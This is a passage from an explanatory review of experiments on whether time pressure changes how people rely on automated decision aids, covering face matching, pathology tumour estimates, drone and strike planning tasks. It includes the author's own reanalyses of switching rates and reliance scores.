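| First answers equally accurate on all pairs | 45% | 46% | 42% |
| First answers 44% accurate where the aid was wrong | 49% | 51% | 47% |
| Gain divided by distance to the aid's accuracy | 50% | 51% | 49% |

All three estimates barely change with the time limit, and all are highest at five seconds. Someone who followed the aid in exactly half of disagreements at every limit would have gained 14.8, 13.4 and 12.4 points, almost the same as participants gained. The short look made people's own answers worse. The aid made up about half of that loss, though people did not become noticeably more willing to follow it.

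A rise of a few points is still possible, because each rate has a standard error of at least 1.4 points. The experimenters published both answers and the verdict for every trial, so anyone could replace these estimates with exact counts.

The result also concerns only the time for looking at the faces. A deadline on the final answer might have had a different effect.

### The six wrong verdicts

In each block of 26 pairs, the aid wrongly said "same" once and wrongly said "different" once. Participants were less accurate on these pairs after seeing the aid's verdict than before, because some of them changed a right answer to a wrong one. Relative to its initial level, accuracy fell by 44.4 per cent after a two-second look, 45.3 per cent after five seconds and 31.1 per cent after ten.

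These percentages are close to the share of correct first answers that people gave up, because hardly anyone switched away from the aid's verdict. The published rates imply about 1,660 switches in the whole experiment, 1,651 of them towards the aid.

Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the aid's errors when they had less time. They tested whether the fall in accuracy when the aid was wrong depended on the time limit, and found no significant effect (p = .29). They add that the percentages were in the predicted direction, and that the aid made only two errors per block, which gave participants few chances to correct it.

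These differences rest on few answers. If first accuracy on these pairs was 44 per cent at every time limit, the 129 participants together gave about 114 right first answers at each. They lost about 51 of these after two seconds, 52 after five and 36 after ten, so the difference between the shortest and longest looks is about 15 answers. The average participant had less than one right answer per block to lose, so the experiment can't show which people are prone to accepting the aid's mistakes.

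The test also measured the fall in percentage points, rather than as a share of the right answers people started with. Time pressure lowered accuracy on these pairs, so hurried people had fewer right answers to give up. If people were first right on 40 per cent of the pairs after two seconds and on 50 per cent after ten, which is compatible with the published totals, the reported falls would be 17.8 and 15.6 points. A test in points would find almost no difference between them, although hurried people would have given up 44 per cent of their right answers and unhurried people only 31 per cent.

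So the non-significant result is poor evidence that hurry makes no difference. If we treat every answer as independent, the 13-point gap between those two shares is about twice its standard error, which would usually count as a hint that hurry matters. But the comparison was chosen after the results were known, and the five-second figure is as high as the two-second one. The experiment also used only six pairs of faces. Its results slightly favour the view that hurried people accept more of the aid's mistakes, but they leave the question open.

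*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises a vehicle-management experiment in which people detected fewer of the aid's errors when the time limit was shorter.

### Why it is hard to supply more errors

Rare errors are a problem for any experiment on a good aid. Hua and colleagues recommend using more trials, so that the aid makes more errors at the same reliability. Ten errors per block would then require 130 pairs per block, or 390 in all. Their 78 pairs took participants nearly 22 minutes on average, so the longer version would take about an hour and 50 minutes, long enough for fatigue to become a problem.

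A less reliable aid would make more mistakes in the same time, but people would probably treat it differently. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) cite two relevant experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one, people adjusted their reliance to the system's accuracy even when nobody told them what it was. In the other, people followed the system more when they were told a higher accuracy figure, although its true accuracy stayed the same. The 92.3 per cent figure that Hua's participants read in their instructions may therefore have affected how many mistakes they accepted.

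The simplest remedy is to recruit more people. Four times as many participants would halve the uncertainty about the average, but the conclusion would still depend on the same six pairs unless the aid failed on different pairs for different people.

### Sharing a mistake and adopting one

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) make a simulated aid fail on the pairs that a real network finds hardest, because real systems go wrong on pairs of different people whose faces the system rates as very similar, or on two photographs of the same person that look unusually different. Earlier experimenters had scattered the errors at random, so their simulated aids could fail on pairs that no real system would get wrong.

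Participants' first answers on these pairs were only about 44 per cent correct, which is worse than guessing, so the faces must have misled them too. On about 56 per cent of the trials where the aid was wrong, the participant had already made the same mistake before seeing its verdict. After the advice, about 73 per cent of answers on these trials were wrong. Roughly three-quarters of these wrong answers were therefore mistakes people had made independently, and only a quarter came from switching to the aid's answer. A study that showed the advice first could have counted them all as acceptance of the aid's errors.

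People also accept errors that they would probably have caught alone, so shared difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In one experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the aid make its errors on pairs that more than 89 per cent of people judged correctly without help. Participants still often failed to correct the aid, and they also overruled many of its correct judgements.

People may also accept one kind of wrong verdict more readily than the other. At a border, a wrong "same" lets an impostor through and a wrong "different" delays an honest traveller. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, an experiment without an aid, participants leaned towards "same" in block after block. Someone with that tendency would already agree with many wrong "same" verdicts and might resist wrong "different" ones. With one wrong verdict of each kind at each time limit, the two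 effects could cancel out unnoticed.

### The same experiment with an easier test

Hua and colleagues had first run the experiment with the short form of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of face pairs. The pattern matched their predictions, but the effects weren't significant despite a large sample. They thought participants had done too well without help for the aid to make much difference, so they assembled the harder pairs. They preregistered both experiments and disclosed the result of the first, but the significant interaction came only on the second attempt.

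Hua's honours thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), describes an experiment with the same three limits, the same easier test and 56 first-year students. It may be a separate, smaller study. The students were right on 84.5 per cent of pairs before the advice and 89.1 per cent after it. They switched on 8.2, 6.7 and 7.1 per cent of trials with limits of two, five and ten seconds, but chance could easily produce these differences (p = .33).

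The limits did not significantly lower the students' accuracy, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of time pressure. It does suggest that people follow an aid less when they find the task easier. By the same rough arithmetic, and if accuracy was equal on all pairs, the students disagreed with the aid on about 21 per cent of trials and gave way in about 35 per cent of those disagreements, compared with about 45 per cent in the harder test. The samples also differed, as the students were earning course credit and the people who took the harder test were paid volunteers recruited online.

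The thesis also reports an experiment without time limits, in which 74 people used the easier test with a 95 per cent reliable aid. On the pairs that the aid got wrong, they switched to its answer on 14.2 per cent of trials, and their final accuracy was 64.5 per cent. This implies that about 78 per cent of their first answers were right and that they abandoned about 18 per cent of those. In the main experiment, with harder faces and limited viewing, people abandoned about 40 per cent of their right answers.

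Answering before seeing the verdict does not seem to have protected these people from the aid's mistakes. A comparison group of 74 people from another study, who saw the verdict together with the faces, were right on 68.2 per cent of the pairs that the aid got wrong, slightly more often than the group that answered first. This difference means little, because people who answered first saw only four wrong verdicts each and those in the comparison group only about two.

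### Unsure people switch most

In the main experiment, participants answered "same" or "different" and marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite. Their confidence was a far better predictor of whether they would switch than the time limit was.

| First answer | How often it was right | Switched, aid right | Switched, aid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57.1% | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 63.2% | 16% | 15.4% |
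| Definitely | 73.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Part of this is again a matter of opportunity, because people who guess are wrong more often and so disagree with the aid more often. But opportunity explains much less here. Assuming equal accuracy on all pairs, people gave way to the aid in about 68 per cent of disagreements when they had guessed, 41 per cent when they had answered "probably", and 22 per cent when they had answered "definitely".

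People were only slightly able to tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice. The last two columns show the same rate of switching for both, but they count every trial, including those on which the person already agreed with the aid. People disagreed with the aid more often on the pairs it got wrong, so the same rate of switching means that they gave way in a smaller share of those disagreements. By my estimate of first accuracy on those pairs, they corrected about 49 per cent of their wrong answers when the aid was right and abandoned about 40 per cent of their right answers when it was wrong.

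Confidence may also explain why giving people less time to look at the faces had so little effect on their willingness to follow the aid. Hua and colleagues found similar confidence at all three time limits. If seeing the faces for only two seconds made people less accurate but not much less confident, they had little reason to defer to the aid more often.

Confident participants were usually wrong to keep their answer when the aid disagreed. If the errors are independent, someone who is right 74 per cent of the time when sure will be right in only about 19 per cent of disagreements with an aid that is right 92.3 per cent of the time. Yet participants who had answered "definitely" kept their answer in more than three-quarters of disagreements.

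Advice can also make people less sure without changing their answer. In the experiment with 56 students, 43 per cent of the "definite" first answers on pairs that the aid got wrong moved towards its verdict, although some of those people may only have become less sure. The answers that moved had all been right, because a "definite" answer that agreed with the aid could move no further. Counts of switched answers miss most such movement, which might matter if officers call a colleague over only when they are in doubt.

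### What accepting mistakes cost

With an aid this good, participants lost far more by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. They lost about 15.4 points of accuracy by keeping wrong answers that the aid had correctly contradicted, and 1.4 points by switching to its wrong verdicts. Switching to its right verdicts added 15.0 points. Overruling the aid's errors, which is the usual reason for having a person check it, gained them about 2 points compared with always accepting its verdict.

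Kokje and colleagues tried to make people accept fewer mistakes by changing when they saw the advice. In one of their three face-matching experiments, a system that was right 92.5 per cent of the time showed its advice only if it contradicted the person's first answer. People followed the advice less than when it appeared alongside the faces. They were more confident when rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

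If participants in Hua's experiment had switched half as often, whatever the verdict, they would have avoided about 0.7 points of error but lost 7.5 points of improvement. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If accepting one impostor were as bad as turning away a dozen honest travellers, an airport might prefer officers who were less willing to accept the aid's "same" verdicts, even if they made more mistakes overall.

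## Do the findings hold for professionals and for more complex decisions?

The main face-matching experiment tested volunteers recruited online, not passport officers. Most of the other experiments also tested students or volunteers, usually on a yes-or-no question that takes a few seconds. Professionals may respond differently because they are probably better at the task, so by the weighted average they have less to gain from following an aid and more to lose from a poor one. Many decisions at work are also more complex than "target" or "no target". If people have to weigh several facts, checking the aid's advice takes longer, and a deadline leaves less time for it.

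Hua and colleagues cite an experiment without an automated aid in which professional facial examiners, like novices, did worse when they saw the faces for 2 seconds than for 30. They also note that passport control has target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. That is much longer than the laboratory limits, although an officer presumably has more to do in that time than compare faces.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

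The clearest evidence on professionals comes from an experiment in which pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes it most fully. *Stuck on Suggestions* and the companion paper on automation bias analyse the same data, so the three papers count as one experiment.

The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. Just over half had more than 15 years' experience. Each person judged 20 images alone and the same 20 two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real cell-detection model trained on only one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

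In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers chose ten seconds because that was the fastest person's average time per image in their pilot test. The image blurred after three-quarters of the countdown, but the program still accepted late answers. The countdown therefore worked more like a limit of seven or eight seconds on viewing the image than like a response deadline.

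| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Rosbach and colleagues tested the difference in reliance by comparing each person's average score with and without the countdown. It was significant in a one-tailed test (p = .005), which checks only for a change in the expected direction, and in the companion paper's two-tailed test (p < .01). Based on the published figures, the true increase is probably between about 0.02 and 0.10. *Stuck on Suggestions*, which leaves out judgements with undefined scores, gives almost the same result.

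The countdown added 1.7 points to the average error when people worked alone and only 0.5 when they had the AI. This resembles the protection that Rieger and Manzey found with simulated medical images, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two increases was not significant (p = .46), and the increase without the AI was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = .045).

The analysis may have treated the 112 averages, four from each person, as coming from 112 different people, which would explain its 108 degrees of freedom. A comparison within each person would probably have detected smaller effects. Everyone worked without the AI first, so practice could explain part of the AI's benefit. Practice can't explain the difference between the two time conditions, because the researchers randomised their order.

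### Did the countdown make them follow the AI more?

The reliance score also reflects the drift in people's estimates between the two rounds. Hurried estimates probably drift more, which would raise the score even if people gave the AI no more weight.

In the earlier example, a person first estimates 30 per cent and ignores an AI figure of 50. A drift of 5 points in either direction gives an average score of 0.21, and a drift of 10 points gives 0.38. In the experiment, the countdown increased people's unaided errors by about 13 per cent. If their drift grew in the same proportion, the average score would rise by 0.02 to 0.04, which is roughly one-third to two-thirds of the 0.06 rise that the researchers measured.

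*Stuck on Suggestions* also estimates reliance with a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a mixture of the person's first estimate and the AI's. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for the person's first estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With it, they were 0.50 and 0.48. The paper reports no test of this change, and the model has a similar weakness. If a hurried first estimate reflects the person's view less accurately, it will predict their final estimate less well, and the model will give more weight to the AI's.

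A control group that made both estimates without the AI would show how much the score rises from drift alone. Until someone runs one, the experiment is evidence of at most a small increase in reliance.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* was mainly about **confirmation bias**, the tendency to accept information more readily when it agrees with what one already thinks. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen this bias but concluded that the pressure had weakened it. For judgements on which the person and the AI had erred in the same direction, they measured how much of the original distance between the two remained in the final estimate. The proportion was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it.

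But a person who always moves the same fraction of the way towards the AI's figure shows the same pattern. Moving 35 per cent of the way leaves 65 per cent of the distance, and moving 44 per cent leaves 56, so the simplest explanation is that the drop reflects the same increase in reliance. The drop is also only about 1.4 times its standard error. Rosbach and colleagues ran a second analysis to rule out the possibility that a fixed fraction was imitating confirmation bias, but they did not split that analysis by time pressure.

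### Right estimates that became wrong

Some laboratory tests of tumour DNA need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in a sample that has too few, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. In the companion paper, Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true percentage.

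In 67 of the 560 judgements with the AI, people moved from their own side of the threshold to the AI's. Of these moves, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. These moves alone resulted in nine fewer correct classifications, even though the AI reduced the average error in percentage points.

Of the 38 overturned judgements, which are 7 per cent of the total, 19 were among the 280 made under the countdown and 19 among the 280 made without it. So the experiment found no sign that professionals gave up more correct judgements when hurried. However, with counts this small, the data are compatible with a countdown that nearly doubled the rate or nearly halved it. Some of the 38 may also be drift, because a person whose first estimate was 27 per cent needs to move only slightly to cross the line.

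The rate in face matching, measured in the same way, was 1.4 per cent. The face-matching aid made only a few errors, whereas the pathology AI gave people many more opportunities to accept a wrong figure, so the 7 per cent doesn't mean that pathologists are more gullible than volunteers. To compare the two groups, we would need to know how many images the pathologists first judged correctly and the AI got wrong.

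Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made the overturned judgements worse, though not more frequent. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues only describe this difference and did not test it. With 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference is only about 1.35 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

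### Does experience help?

The experiment had no novice group, so it can't show directly whether professionals respond to a deadline differently from novices. *Stuck on Suggestions* divides its pathologists into four bands of experience, from under five years to over fifteen, and finds that reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 with each successive band. Only two of the 28 pathologists had less than five years' experience. The analysis also leaves out time pressure, so we don't know whether the countdown affected more experienced pathologists less.

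Relying less on advice helps only if people reject the bad advice. The pathologists seem to have been quite selective. When the AI's figure was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, its weight in their final estimate was 0.74, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap would appear even if they ignored the AI, because someone whose first estimate was unusually bad will probably make a better second one, which will be closer to an accurate AI figure.

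As in face matching, time pressure hardly changed people's confidence, which averaged 3.65 on a five-point scale without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Other research suggests that knowledge may help people who are hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with help from an AI. Having less time made it harder for people to move away from the AI's prediction, and those with relevant knowledge moved away from it more effectively.

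### Advice that takes time to check

A pathologist can form an impression of an image at a glance, but choosing which of several uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission takes more deliberate comparison. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants this task. An aid recommended a vehicle, and participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation.

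With 12 seconds, participants used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. They may have rejected more of its good advice, accepted more of its bad advice, or both. The drop in error detection that Salatino and colleagues summarise comes from this experiment.

This is the reverse of the gain that Rice and his co-authors found with a highly reliable aid. The time needed for checking may explain the difference. In an invented example, people accept 95 per cent of an aid's good advice and, given enough time, catch 70 per cent of its errors. If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, they are right in 90 per cent of cases. If a deadline reduces the share of errors they catch to 40 per cent, they are right in 84 per cent. With a 95 per cent reliable aid, the same change lowers their accuracy by only 1.5 points, from about 94 per cent to 92, and they would do better than either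 by accepting all its advice.

So a deadline does the most harm when people could check the advice well given enough time, and the aid is wrong often enough for checking to matter. In the target-detection experiments, people given longer mostly used the extra time to overrule an aid that was right. The alien-prescription puzzles were closer to the vehicle task, since participants could check the advice by reasoning, and hurried people who saw the advice first repeated more of its errors.

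Tatasciore and Loft also varied the aid's **transparency**, meaning how much it reveals about its reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a widely used model with three levels. At the first level, the aid shows its goal. The second level adds the reasons for its advice, and the third adds the predicted outcome of accepting it. Earlier experiments with vehicle tasks had found that people used more transparent aids more accurately, without slowing down or having a higher workload.

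In the experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, greater transparency again improved accuracy, and participants trusted the aid more and found it more usable. But it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process the extra information. Showing the aid's reasoning could still be worthwhile, because it improves overall accuracy even if time pressure does as much harm as before.

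### Asking the aid for a plan

In the experiments so far, the aid gives its advice whether or not the person wants it. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues let people decide whether to ask for it. They analysed data from 16 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who planned a missile strike by matching missiles to missions. Some requirements were strict, such as the type of warhead, and others were preferences, such as a high chance of hitting the target. Participants could match the missiles by hand or call a tool that produced a plan. The tool's plans always met the strict requirements but were usually not the best possible, and participants knew this.

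Each participant did two five-minute scenarios. In one of them, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the mission priorities, which left 90 seconds to replan the strike. The odds of making more calls to the tool were twice as high in this scenario (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds would, for example, raise the share of people who call the tool at least once from a third to a half.

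Boussemart and colleagues conclude that time pressure led people to use automation more. They also checked that the number of calls to the tool did not differ significantly in the first three and a half minutes, when the two scenarios were alike. But the new orders both shortened the time available and made the existing plan obsolete, so people had to make a second plan. Someone who called the tool once for each plan would call it once in the calm scenario and twice in the hurried one, without being any more willing to depend on it. A third scenario with new orders and plenty of time would separate these explanations.

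Quality did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The researchers suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to lower it, or that the tool made up for the loss. They also found no significant change in strategy, which they measured by counting three common sequences of mouse actions. One sequence was choosing a criterion, calling the tool and evaluating the match it proposed. If people called the tool more often without performing this sequence more often, some may have stopped evaluating its proposals. However, a study of 16 people could also have missed an increase in the sequence.

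The participants' accounts show that pressure can also keep people from using an aid. Several said afterwards that they should have called the tool when the orders changed, but had felt too pressed to think clearly. Others avoided it in both scenarios because they disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm they knew was imperfect, or thought it wasn't worth the effort to learn. These people seemed to suffer most when the priorities changed. The best score in the hurried scenario came from someone who trusted the tool, called it after the new orders, and improved its plan by changing a pair of assignments.

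Someone who accepts an aid's plan can spend the remaining seconds improving its weakest part, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no answer such as "no target". An aid that produces a whole plan also saves far more time than one that answers a question people could settle themselves in a few seconds. We might therefore expect hurried people to gain more from following an aid when they are planning than when they are searching for a target. The experiment by Boussemart and colleagues is compatible with this but too small to establish it.

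The study's participants were not professional strike planners. One, an experienced US Air Force officer used to planning flights with a computer, considered the tool's plan good enough.

### Decisions without a right answer

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Each took the role of a drone operator who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In half of the conditions, an AI system gave a recommendation after the participant had reviewed the scenario.

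Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and others clearly ruled it out. The rest were moral dilemmas, in which an attack would eliminate enemies but probably harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding fire could endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the clear cases for attack, 2 per cent of the clear cases against, and 60 per cent of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues had predicted that hurried participants would rely on the AI more and that this would change their decisions, but the only effect they report on how often people attacked is that of scenario type.

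That result shows little about whether hurried people followed the AI. In the clear cases, they almost always made the expected choice anyway. In the dilemmas, they could have followed the AI more without changing their share of attacks. Suppose a participant working alone attacks in 60 per cent of the dilemmas, and the AI recommends attacking in 60 per cent, but not always the same ones. The participant could copy every recommendation and still attack 60 per cent of the time. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare each decision with the AI's recommendation, but they don't report how often the two matched or how often the AI was right.

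Another problem is that the next scenario began if a participant had not decided in time, so the slowest decisions were presumably not recorded. With a four-second limit, these would tend to be the difficult ones. The published statistics also imply that the analysis of attacks covered only about 28 of the 36 participants.

The experiment found clearer effects on how responsible people felt. After each decision, participants rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with a 15-second limit and 70.8 with a four-second limit. In the dilemmas, the shorter limit lowered it from 73.8 to 70.3.

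Salatino and colleagues take the lower responsibility ratings under the short time limit to support the idea that time pressure may lead people to rely too much on automation. But the ratings under each limit combine decisions made with and without the AI, and the researchers report no sign that the effect of the time limit depended on whether people had the AI. People who had four seconds to decide may have felt less responsible simply because they had so little time to think.
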